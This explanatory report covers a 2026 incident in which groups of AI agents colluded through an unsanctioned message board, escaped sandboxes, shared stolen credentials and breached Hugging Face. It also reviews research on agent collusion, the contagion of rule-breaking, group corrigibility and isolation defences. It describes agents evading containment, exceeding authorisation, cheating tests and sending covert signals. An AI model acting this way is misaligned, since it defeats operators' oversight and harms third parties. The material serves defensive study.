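In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI predicted that attackers would refine groups of agents and use them deliberately against organisations. It called this "a credible near-term threat" and expected the attacks to be more sophisticated than the one its own agents had carried out. It advised organisations to assume that attackers can follow many routes at once and combine weaknesses that look minor separately.

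GTG-1002 had already deliberately directed groups of agents a year before the July incident. That incident provided new evidence that a group could complete a whole attack without anyone approving its steps.

By November, hackers were deliberately using agents to run attacks without human involvement. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), Google found a system of several agents that discovered and exploited flaws with no human involvement at any stage of the intrusion. The data it had collected suggested that its targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. People still directed the attack in the sense that they built the system for that purpose, but it lacked the approval points at which GTG-1002's operators could have stopped. Google's account is also useful because it comes from a company other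 than Anthropic or OpenAI, though Google sells AI and security products too.

Other reports that autumn suggest deliberate use of agents for hacking was spreading. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes a hacking platform with 44 agents. Zorz's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that hackers linked to China used the same platform and another called ARTEX.

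Cost could slow the spread. Fetterman cites an estimate by Noam Brown of OpenAI that using four agents to finish a job in half the time one would take costs twice as much. But Anthropic found that ShinyHunters affiliates stole their victims' keys to AI services and ran further attacks at the victims' expense.

It is less clear that these attacks have been more sophisticated than the one in July, as OpenAI expected they would be. Google found that the automated tools gave up stealth for speed and left plenty of evidence. They can still do serious harm. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure.

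## Experiments that measure collusion and the harm it adds

In controlled experiments, researchers can run the same task with and without a private channel, a team or a bad example, and measure the difference. They can't do this with the Hugging Face breach, because nobody can rerun it with the agents kept apart. The experiments have mostly used games and office tasks, which are easier to control but differ somewhat from a real break-in.

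### Collusive talk and collusive action

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) audit teams of agents that are supposed to cooperate. The agents arrange hospital transfers, share out software jobs or schedule meetings, and their operator wants them to maximise a team score. In the main test, two agents get a channel that their teammates cannot see, but their instructions still mention only the team's goal. In the control runs, all the agents talk on one public channel.

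The researchers look for collusion in two places. For talk, GPT-5.4 reads the messages and rates them from 0 to 5. For action, they calculate each agent's regret, which is the reward it missed by not making its best choice, given what everyone else chose. They then compare the pair with the rest of the team:

$$\text{coalition advantage} = \text{average regret of the others} - \text{average regret of the pair}$$

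If the two agents each missed 1 point and their teammates missed 4 on average, the advantage is 3. If the advantage grows when the pair gets its private channel, that counts as a sign of collusive action, whatever the messages contain.

The two measures often gave different results. The private channel increased the pair's advantage in 11 of 19 models, but raised the talk score by a point or more in only two. Reading only the messages would have missed most of the cases that the action measure picked out. In other cases, agents planned in their messages to collude but then often chose ordinary actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper".

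The figure of 11 models is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts any increase, however small. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, the advantage would still rise in 11 or more of the 19 models about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models. An increase in 15 or more would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. These results are good evidence that agents can collude when told to, but much weaker evidence that a private channel alone is enough to make them start.

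It is also unclear whether the unprompted cases count as collusion. In the published example, one agent suggests that the pair avoid taking the same job, as a good colleague would. The channel did little damage to the team's overall results in these runs. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra chance to talk.

Deliberate colluders did more or less harm depending on their jobs. In the hospital test, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than pairs from ordinary departments. When their aim was sabotage, the team's regret rose from roughly 0.04–0.09 to 0.16–0.30, on a scale where 0 is the best possible result. In a company, an agent that holds valuable credentials would be in a similar position.

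### Whether agents accept a secret advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, let agents decide whether to accept a secret tool, whereas Nakamura and colleagues gave agents the private channel. They used two four-player games: Liar's Bar, a card game of bluffing, and Cleanup, in which players compete for apples but must also clean a river to keep the orchard growing. Zeng and Rudzicz offered one player either a private channel or secret strategic hints, and described the tool as secret and unfair to the others. The player could decline without penalty. If it accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

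Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer but formed an alliance in only 30% of cases for the channel and 3% for the hints. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 23% and 5%.

Claude's refusals caused almost all of these failures. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose Claude as their partner for the hints in 97% and 95% of cases, and it turned them down every time. If they had picked at random among the other three players, one player who always refused would have blocked only a third of their alliances. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always chose GPT-4.1 instead, and 97% of its offers led to a working alliance.

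One model could block most alliances because it was popular and the rules ended an offer after one refusal. Neither condition held on OpenAI's message board, where an agent could post to everyone at once, and one reader's refusal to join did not stop others from using the post.

Claude's refusals also depended on how the offer was worded. When the offer described the same private tools neutrally, without calling them unfair, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. Claude and Qwen accepted harmless tools offered in the same neutral wording at most 37% of the time, so they were not simply accepting whatever was offered. A stray credential or a note from another agent comes with no warning that using it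 would be unfair, so the neutral offers are probably the better guide to behaviour outside a test.

Incentives had a less consistent effect. Without an instruction to maximise points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14% of the time but still accepted the channel every time.

Zeng and Rudzicz had four small models play the games with the tools to measure the tools' effect. In Liar's Bar, allies with a private channel challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points a game. Most of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. In Cleanup, equality of rewards, where 1 means that all players earn the same, was 0.67 with the private channel and 0.94 without it. So a two-member alliance can take a great deal from the other players when the rules reward it. The models in these experiments were much weaker than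 the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

### How team structure affects harmful requests

A group can also do harm without any of its members seeking an advantage. Hagag and colleagues tested 13 arrangements of agents, including a coordinator with specialists that carried out a task a single agent had refused. The study measured misuse by a malicious user rather than collusion. The table shows how often agents running on GPT-4o completed the harmful task.

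| Arrangement | Web browsing | Writing code | Using a desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| Coordinator with four specialists | 31% | 18% | 9% |
| Chain of four, each passing work to the next | 16% | 43% | 16% |
| Four specialists, all in contact with each other | 7% | 21% | 14% |

No arrangement was safest in every test. The researchers attribute much of the difference to what each agent could see. In the web-browsing test, every agent in the fully connected team could see the whole request and refuse it, unlike the specialists under a coordinator. In the coding test, the chain resembled an ordinary engineering process, and a harmful request may have looked like a normal specification by the time it reached the later agents. The desktop figures are less reliable because that test had only 44 harmful tasks, so a rate of 5% represents two tasks.

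Adding an agent sometimes reduced harm. A coordinator with a single helper completed 5% of the harmful browsing tasks, half as many as one agent alone. The most harmful browsing team had two specialists and completed 38% of these tasks. It was also slightly better than the single agent at legitimate tasks, so a company that chose by performance on legitimate tasks could unknowingly pick the more dangerous option.

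The choice of model mattered at least as much. GPT-5.4 completed no more than 3% of the harmful browsing tasks in any arrangement, and none of the harmful coding tasks. Qwen3-VL's completion rate rose from 9% alone to 40% with two specialists. Letting agents see each other's work reduced harm consistently in only one of six comparisons.

### How far a group amplifies harm

Completion rates do not reveal how far damage travels after it starts. Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, tried to measure this in a simulated finance company with seven specialist agents running on GPT-4o-mini. They ran each request twice from the same starting data, once normally and once after tampering with one or more agents. An agent's harm is the difference between its output in the two runs, taking account of changed numbers, names, text and approvals. Local harm is the total for the agents they tampered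 with, and global harm is the total for every agent that took part:

$$\text{harm amplification} = \frac{\text{global harm}}{\text{local harm}}$$

In one scenario, the financial analyst agent reported a false stock price. The local harm was 0.16 and the global harm was 0.55, so the amplification was about 3.4 (0.55 / 0.16). About 0.39 of the global harm came from agents that nobody had tampered with but that had relied on the false price.

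Rahman and colleagues define collusion as several compromised agents supporting one another's false reports. Colluding groups caused more global harm than single compromised agents (1.09 against 0.87), and their attacks succeeded more often (69% against 58%). Amplification was lower, averaging 1.5 with collusion and 3.9 across all scenarios with one compromised agent. This is because tampering with several agents makes the local harm large from the start and leaves fewer honest agents for it to spread to.

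The amplification ratio can also mislead by falling when global harm does not. One defence, which checked each agent's answer against the record of its work, reduced successful attacks in the stock-price scenario from 44% to 6%. Global harm stayed at 0.55, but local harm rose to 0.36, so amplification fell to 1.5. Local harm may have risen because blocking an agent's answer also counts as a change. Anyone who uses amplification to compare systems therefore needs to check both harm totals and whether the attack succeeded.

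The agents in this study did not decide to collude, since the researchers altered their outputs. The comparison with corrupted shared information may be more useful for understanding a breach. When Rahman and colleagues left the agents alone and put false information in their common store, attacks succeeded 71% of the time, about as often as with several compromised agents.

### Diffusion of responsibility

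Teams can also let harm through because each member leaves it to the others to intervene. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

One job was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but they could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would bring the average to $1,445. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

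With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases that a team caught was 59 percentage points lower than the share a single agent caught, so the team missed another 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. But in a second job, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer could not have predicted either result from the other, or from testing a single agent.

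The transcripts suggest why the sepsis teams did badly. Each programmer worked on its own part, so the team was less likely than a single agent to test the finished program and discover that it missed patients. Teams that did discover this were less likely to fix it, and some agents explained the problem away or treated it as somebody else's. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

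This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility in the sepsis task. However, the AI model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The evidence is weaker in the recommender task, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

A group chat raised the sepsis teams' average score by about 13 points, but the gain could have been due to chance. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap either, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Naming one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it, raised the score by 26 points. Adding a written statement of the safety requirements brought the gain to 32 points. This combination was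 the most dependable option and also worked in most of the other tests, including one in which agents wrote consulting proposals.

These teams were not colluding, but diffusion of responsibility can help a breach grow. No agent in the Hugging Face incident alerted a human, and some reasoned that reporting was not their job. A safety lead might help in a team that a company sets up. It is less clear how one would have helped on the message board, where the agents had met without OpenAI's approval and any coordinator had appointed itself. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and the safety leads in their tests had no reason to want the harmful result.

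### How readily bad behaviour spreads

Anderson's view that the spread of bad ideas is easy to contain for now rests on *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026). *Mind Viruses* examines ideas that lead agents to pass them on. In one setting, an agent with such an idea joined five others on a programming project. The researchers counted another agent as converted only if it clearly advocated the idea in its own memory file. In another setting, the idea had to pass along a chain of agents that met briefly and then lost their memory of the conversation.

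Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 adopted the idea that AI should dominate humans, but those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. In the chains, many messages became milder as agents retold them. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost completely immune to them.

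Agents that adopted the harmful ideas often discussed isolating or "purging" colleagues that had not, and sometimes both agents in the discussion were later converts. They rarely acted on a large scale, and an agent went as far as probing the cloud service it was running on in only one of 20 trials. But an idea can spread through a large population even if its conversion rate is low. If one conversation in 20 converts the listener, the idea will tend to spread once each converted agent talks to more than 20 others.

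Two later experiments found that agents copied bad behaviour much more readily. Newsroom America's *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (2026) reports on work by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, who gave agents programming exercises with a faulty automated test. The agents had instructions not to bypass the test and could report the fault instead. Of those that saw a colleague get away with a shortcut, 94% broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

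In the other experiment, from *Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026), an agent had to write a financial report that required a file from a forbidden folder. It could ask for help instead of opening the folder. Its ten teammates were scripts written by the researchers. When teammates argued for opening the folder, the agent opened it in 9–17% of runs instead of 33%. When teammates promised to obey the rule and then reported that they had opened the folder, the rate rose from 44% with no such reversals to 98% with eight. The agent broke the rule more than 400 times and never gave a teammate's behaviour as a reason.

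Laurmaa works for Check Point, which sells security products, and tuned the task so that the agent would start out undecided. Even so, the result suggests that the studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of influence. Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly tested persuasion, which agents seem fairly good at resisting. Vaid and Laurmaa tested the influence of example, and an agent can also learn from an example that a shortcut works and that others have accepted it. The message board had plenty of examples, in the form of working credentials and reports of success. One of OpenAI's agents mentioned its peers as a reason to continue, so the influence is sometimes visible in an agent's reasoning.

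Models differ here too. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut. In networks of 256 agents, the share breaking the rule grew from 11% to 30% over successive rounds, but warnings from honest agents slowed the increase.

Researchers disagree about whether reminders protect agents. In three-player games of trust and betrayal, *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that repeating an agent's original instructions often made its drift towards selfish behaviour worse. The warning that worked for Papadopoulos and colleagues named a specific threat, whereas repeated instructions may give an agent nothing new to use against one. Timing probably matters too. According to *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), giving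 agents a simple prior belief can protect them from a false claim, but removing a claim that a group already believes is harder than preventing it.

### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

If a group of agents goes wrong, its operator needs to be able to stop it. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves mathematically that individually corrigible agents can form a group that is not corrigible. The proof concerns agents that choose strategically in response to one another.

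To see how this can happen, suppose a job has an 80% chance of gaining an agent's user 10 points and a 20% chance of losing the user 10. If the agent starts immediately, the user gains 6 points on average. If it checks first, the user will stop it in the bad cases, and the average rises to 8. A lone agent that wants the best result for its user will therefore check.

Suppose two such agents, with different users, compete for a job that only one can do. If both check, each has an even chance of getting the job and can expect 4 points. If one starts immediately while the other checks, the one that starts gets the job and can expect 6 points, and the other gets nothing. If both start immediately, each can expect 3. Starting immediately is better for each agent whatever the other does, so neither checks, even though both users would be better off if both agents did.

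Real agents do not calculate this neatly, and a proof that something can happen does not show how often it will. But the proof does mean that an operator cannot assume an off switch that works on one agent will work on a group. Anthropic's programming agents were in a similar race when they fought over whose version of a program would survive.

### From games and office tasks to a security breach

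The experiments give conflicting evidence on whether better models will solve the problem. Stronger models were better at resisting harmful requests in Hagag and colleagues' study and harmful ideas in Papadopoulos and colleagues' study, but the most capable model had the largest safety gap in the sepsis task. These tasks may require different skills. An agent must recognise a plainly harmful request to refuse it, but to catch a fault in another agent's work, it must also decide that the fault is its responsibility.

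In most of these studies, the researchers supplied the private channel, the compromised agent or the first bad example. The studies are therefore better evidence of what happens after a group starts to go wrong than of how often groups start to. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats starting and continuing as separate processes, and proposes that agents may rarely invent a harmful shortcut but readily continue one that reaches them as an established plan. Vaid's figures of 4% and 94% fit that idea, as does the growth of the attack on Hugging Face after the first stolen secrets appeared on the board.

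Specific numbers carry over less well. A round of Liar's Bar lasts minutes and has fixed rewards, and each task in Colosseum amounts to a single round of choices. OpenAI's agents worked for days, kept what they found and built their own channels. None of these studies measured stolen records or hours of lost service, so an amplification of 3.4 in a simulated finance company does not mean that a group of agents would steal 3.4 times as many records as one.

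Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations of agent groups and list isolating the effect of interaction as an open problem. Researchers could apply their with-and-without comparison to a breach like the one in July by giving agents an impossible test in a closed copy of a company's network, with a message board in only half of the runs. Using the same number of agents and the same amount of computation in every run, they could then count the machines the agents reached, the records they copied and the services they interrupted.

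## Isolation measures that keep one agent's breach from spreading

The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed keys, a place to share what they found, and a way out of their sandboxes onto the internet. An operator who removes any one of these can stop a similar breach or confine it to a single agent. Isolation limits what agents can reach, so it can work whether they are colluding, misled or following a criminal's orders. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 contains the most detailed public example, a plan that the company has since had to tighten.

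### Credentials and permissions

Before July, many of OpenAI's sandboxes used the same credential for the package store. When a thousand agents share a credential, the operator cannot tell from the logs which of them used it, and cannot cancel it for one agent without cutting off the rest. If each agent has its own credential, the operator can trace its use to that agent, and a thief gets only that agent's access. The operator can also make each credential expire when its run ends, so it is useless to any later agent that finds it.

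Least privilege, which means giving each agent only the permissions it needs, limits what a stolen credential can be used for. It is hard to apply because a permission can allow more than its name suggests. In OpenAI's rebuilt store, permission to install packages also let agents leave messages. Agents can also combine their limited permissions, so an operator deciding what each agent may do has to consider which agents can contact each other.

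Permissions that are safe at the start of a task may not stay safe. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied too much on an assessment made before the test began. Alabi thinks that whenever an agent gains a new capability during a long task, the operator should reconsider which tools it can use and whether the task should continue. Such reviews would have suited the July tests, in which some agents ran for days and kept acquiring access, but they work only if the operator notices that an agent has gained a new capability.

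Agents can also share credentials that their operator doesn't control. The 14 keys that an agent shared on 10 July belonged to Hugging Face users who had no connection with OpenAI. OpenAI could not have cancelled the keys or limited their permissions, so it could only have kept its agents from reaching the site where the keys worked.

### Storage that agents share

Agents in separate sandboxes can pool their discoveries only if they share a place to store them. The safest arrangement is to give each run its own copy of the files it needs, so that agents in other runs can't read what is written there, and to delete the copy afterwards. Deletion stops agents from using what an earlier run left behind, as they did on 19 July with a signing key from another test run.

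Separate copies of a large package collection take up a lot of storage. A single store that agents can read but not change needs less, with people or a separate checking system adding packages on request. Agents may then have to wait for a package they could previously have fetched in seconds.

OpenAI first tried to restrict its store, but agents were leaving messages there again within days. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used to communicate. They then blocked the sandboxes from using the store and later removed it from the sandbox environment.

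### Virtual machines and outbound traffic

Separate storage offers little protection if an agent can take control of the computer running its sandbox, because that computer may be running other sandboxes too. OpenAI's sandboxes were containers, which keep programs apart but let them share the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. The Stack explains that an attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel may gain control of the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the hardware helps separate it from the host, so an agent that exploits a flaw in that kernel still needs a second flaw to escape the virtual machine.

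OpenAI's package store also ran in containers. On 19 July, agents used a recently published kernel flaw to escape one of these containers onto the machine running it, then moved through the connected systems.

Limits on outbound traffic are meant to keep working when a sandbox fails. The operator blocks all connections by default and approves a short list of destinations, which makes it harder for an agent to reach a victim or send stolen data away. OpenAI had such limits in July, and they initially blocked an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. The agent then got online through the package store, which had its own connection.

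OpenAI concluded that banning direct internet access is not enough when agents can reach shared services, cloud systems or private network links that can themselves reach the internet. To close these indirect routes, an operator must identify where every supporting service can connect and restrict it as strictly as the agents that use it.

The operator also has to prevent agents from changing the limits. During the intrusion of 19 July, agents created public entry points to part of OpenAI's research network. The company has since added controls to prevent this, and its plan includes measures to stop agents and compromised services from opening new routes.

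### Two independent layers

OpenAI's plan puts two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work, one in the sandbox and one in the cluster that the sandboxes run on. The cluster's layer is supposed to keep working even if an agent takes over the sandbox completely. Both layers restrict connections to OpenAI's internal systems and to the internet.

The second layer is there because a large group of agents can search for weaknesses much more thoroughly than a person can. A human intruder usually tries the most likely weaknesses and moves on, so an obscure mistake may go unnoticed for years. Hundreds of agents working for days can try the unlikely ones too. OpenAI therefore assumes that agents may find even a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect system, and may also discover unknown flaws. If the barriers are independent, agents have to find a way through all of them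 at once.

An invented example shows how much depends on independence. Suppose that a company sets up many test environments, each with two barriers, and that each barrier has a 1% chance of being open because of a flaw or a mistake. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are open is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001,$$

or one in 10,000. If both rely on the same service and fail only when that service fails, they always fail together, and the chance is one in 100. The second barrier then adds nothing. With 1,000 environments, the company could expect about ten to be completely open. With independent barriers, there would be only about a 10% chance that even one was.

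Partial dependence is nearly as bad. Suppose that half of each barrier's 1% failure rate comes from a shared service and half from its own faults. The shared service fails in 0.5% of environments and opens both barriers, so the chance that both fail is about one in 200. Adding a third barrier that used the same service would hardly reduce this chance, and removing the shared service would reduce it far more.

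These percentages describe barriers that fail at random. But agents that have passed the first barrier can spend days working on the second, and what they learned from the first may help them. The risk is then higher than one in 10,000, even if the barriers have nothing in common. This is a reason to make the barriers different in kind, so that a method that defeats one won't work on the other.

Barriers can also weaken after someone has tested them. OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes, made over days or weeks by people who did not realise security was involved, can combine to open a gap. It therefore wants its own models to attack the barriers regularly.

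### Changes made and changes promised in August

OpenAI lists most of its measures under the heading "Changes made", but it describes many of them as still in progress. For example, outbound access "is being restricted", and the remaining services "are being isolated, restricted, or replaced". The table separates the measures OpenAI described as in place by late August from those it was still working on.

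| Area | In place | Still under way |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | A rule that high-risk or untrusted code must run in virtual machines | Moving paused work to environments that meet the new standard |
| Network | Two layers of isolation for high-risk work, with no internet access except through a restricted web service | Limiting the other research clusters to approved destinations |
| Shared services | Removal of the package store from the sandboxes, and of some other services that might be vulnerable | Isolating, restricting or replacing the services that remain |
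| Permissions | Fewer standing privileges, which an account holds even when it does not need them | Tighter control of access to the models themselves |
| Testing | First assessments by security staff | Frequent automated attacks by OpenAI's own models |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, stated that the company already required stronger sandboxes, but that a significant number of training and testing jobs were still paused because they did not yet meet the new requirements. Pausing them was safer than running them in the old environment, but it meant that much of the new system had not yet been used under normal conditions.

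All of this comes from OpenAI's own descriptions. Outsiders could see that the company's plan addressed the routes agents had used in July, but they could not check whether the two layers were independent.

### The September lapse and the move offline

The plan failed an early test on 20 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI published it, when one of the company's internal models got onto the internet during a training run. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that the model used a badly configured DNS server, a machine that translates web names into network addresses. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days.

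OpenAI had designed its new controls to contain agents even if one supporting service failed, but in this case one misconfigured server was apparently enough to let them out. The second layer may not have covered that training run yet, or it may have depended on the same server. Agents had also escaped through a supporting service in July.

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had removed live internet access from all training of its most advanced models. The models now search a stored copy of the web instead. This is stricter than the August plan, which let some research work fetch live pages with case-by-case approval. A stored copy also prevents agents from posting messages on public sites, as some had done on the German wiki. Anthropic had cut live internet access from its internal evaluations two weeks earlier.

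OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new arrangement by trying to escape their virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. According to Constantin, the models used hundreds of billions of tokens and found real flaws. Some models combined several bugs to escape from virtual machines, and others sent signals between separate machines through shared hardware.

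OpenAI sent fixes to the makers of the affected open-source software, including the Linux kernel, so other companies that use it can benefit. It also began monitoring for the hidden signals. Its agents found no easy way to escape that its monitors would miss, but the company expects future models to discover flaws it does not yet know about.

This is better evidence than the August plan because OpenAI made a serious attempt to break its own barriers and published some of the failures. It shows that virtual machines and separate networks do not completely prevent communication between agents. How much this matters depends on how fast agents can send data. A signal that carries a few characters a minute could still pass on a password, but it could not replace a message board with 70,000 posts and files. The published results do not include the transmission speed.

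OpenAI no longer presents isolation as sufficient. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, it combines sandboxes with alignment training, monitoring and safeguards that block dangerous requests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

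### What isolation costs

Soon after the July incident, security experts said that tests of the most capable models may need air-gapped environments, which have no connection to any outside network, Alspach (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*. OpenAI says that full isolation is not yet possible because its tests need some outside links to run and be monitored. An environment without those links would be harder to escape from, but operators would learn less about what was happening inside it.

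Isolation can disrupt research, as it did at OpenAI. After the incident, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI acknowledges "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no monetary figure. Some of the delay also came from its decision to gather more evidence about the models' behaviour.

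Isolation can also make a breach more likely. An agent cannot honestly complete a task that depends on software packages or data it cannot reach. In May, a spreadsheet task like this led one of OpenAI's agents to probe the package store. A company that takes more of its training offline will create more such tasks unless it checks that everything they need is available inside the isolated environment. The stored copy of the web should help, but it cannot supply pages that nobody saved or information that changes every hour.

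Businesses that use agents for ordinary work have fewer options, because an agent that answers customers' emails or books flights can't do its job offline. A business can still restrict the agent to a few approved network destinations, give it a spending limit and block its access to records it doesn't need. It can also run customer-facing agents separately from those that handle payroll or source code. These limits leave more ways out than an offline test environment does, but an agent doing ordinary work also has less reason to look for one if its task is possible.

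### Sanctioned channels between agents

Agents often do useful work together, and cutting all contact between them would stop that work too. An operator can instead give them one official channel and block all others. OpenAI's collaboration tool, which lets an agent share one task with a few helpers, works roughly this way.

A well-designed channel would admit only agents that share a task. It would authenticate the sender of each message to prevent an outsider or a faulty agent from posing as another agent. It would also keep a record that the agents cannot alter, so that investigators could see which agent told which others about a stolen key. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct much of this information after the July incident.

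Authentication confirms who sent an order, but not whether the sender had the right to give it. In one exchange during the Hugging Face attack, an agent wanted to run code on the company's systems but reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Besides authentication, the first agent needed a rule that no other agent could extend its task to a new target.

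Operators can enforce part of such a rule outside the agents. If a job requires access to another system, the official channel can send the request to a person or to a separate program that holds the credentials, so that one agent can't give another access by approving its request. OpenAI is also building training exercises to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and others to teach them to stay within their original task when another agent tries to persuade them to depart from it.

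An official channel may not be enough for agents that want something the operator would refuse. The agents on the message board were trying to cheat on a test, so they would have had reason to avoid a recorded channel if they had worried about people reading their messages. Training agents with an official tool may also encourage them to improvise their own channels, as OpenAI believes it did. An official channel therefore works best alongside the limits on shared storage and network access, because it gives agents a legitimate way to cooperate but doesn't remove the other ways.

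### Published security guidance

The best-known guidance on agent security comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. In December 2025, it released a list of the ten most serious risks for systems that use agents, compiled with help from more than 100 specialists (OWASP, 2025). Several of these risks are steps in the spread of a breach. In Microsoft's summary, "identity and privilege abuse" includes using inherited credentials to gain unauthorised access, and "cascading failures" occur when a single fault spreads from one agent to others.

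The risk most directly concerned with contact between agents is "insecure inter-agent communication", in which attackers forge, intercept or alter the messages agents send one another. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, attributes it to a lack of encryption, authentication or "semantic validation", which means checking that a message's content makes sense and is acceptable. To address these gaps, an operator would encrypt messages, verify senders and examine what the messages ask for.

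This would protect a sanctioned channel from outsiders, but it would have done little about the message board, because most of the messages there were genuine. Agents really had found the keys they posted. Some agents began to sign their messages, which made the unsanctioned channel more reliable for its users. Checking the content of messages could have exposed the requests for stolen credentials, but only on a channel the operator knew about.

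OWASP also lists "rogue agents", a category that includes concealment and self-directed action. Its example is the Replit agent, which acted alone when it deleted a customer's database. The list appeared seven months before the Hugging Face breach. At that time, there was no public case of a large group of agents attacking a company without orders.

Older government guidance comes closer to addressing unintended channels. Special Publication 800-53, from the US standards agency NIST, is a general catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems and was not written with AI agents in mind. One control requires a system to prevent unauthorised and unintended transfers of information through shared resources. A package store that agents also used to exchange messages would violate it, even if every message were authentic and no attacker were involved. Operators should therefore check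 what each shared service lets agents tell one another, as well as what it lets them do.

Another control in the catalogue calls for searching a system for covert channels, which are ways of communicating that its designers did not intend, and estimating how much information each could carry. NIST includes the rule on shared resources in its standard sets of controls for moderate- and high-impact systems, but none of its standard sets includes the search for covert channels, so an agency has to choose to add it. Few operators of ordinary software would need this search, but the signals that OpenAI's agents sent through shared hardware suggest that companies testing the most capable models need it.

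## Monitoring, emergency stops and incident response

When isolation fails, the operator has to notice the breach and stop the agents before the breach grows. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in May, on 27 June and on 5 July 2026. They let the agents keep working or restarted the work within days, and on 11 July agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The warnings that OpenAI missed

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's technical report does not describe any response.

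A clearer warning came on 27 June, when a security tool detected scanning of the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain this advice, but ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software, so an attack during the test may have looked normal even though the target was wrong. Agents had gained administrator access to the store the day before, and they kept using it for another week.

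The leaders who handled the 4 July outage did not know about the board. Responders had identified the board eight days before the repair began, so Anderson's statement that OpenAI cleared it "without detecting it" is true of those leaders but not of the whole company. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took a harsher view when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs that its agents had escaped (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). This allegation fits the decision of 27 June better than the handling of the outage, when the people in charge did not know an important fact that their colleagues knew. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

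### From the alert of 19 July to containment

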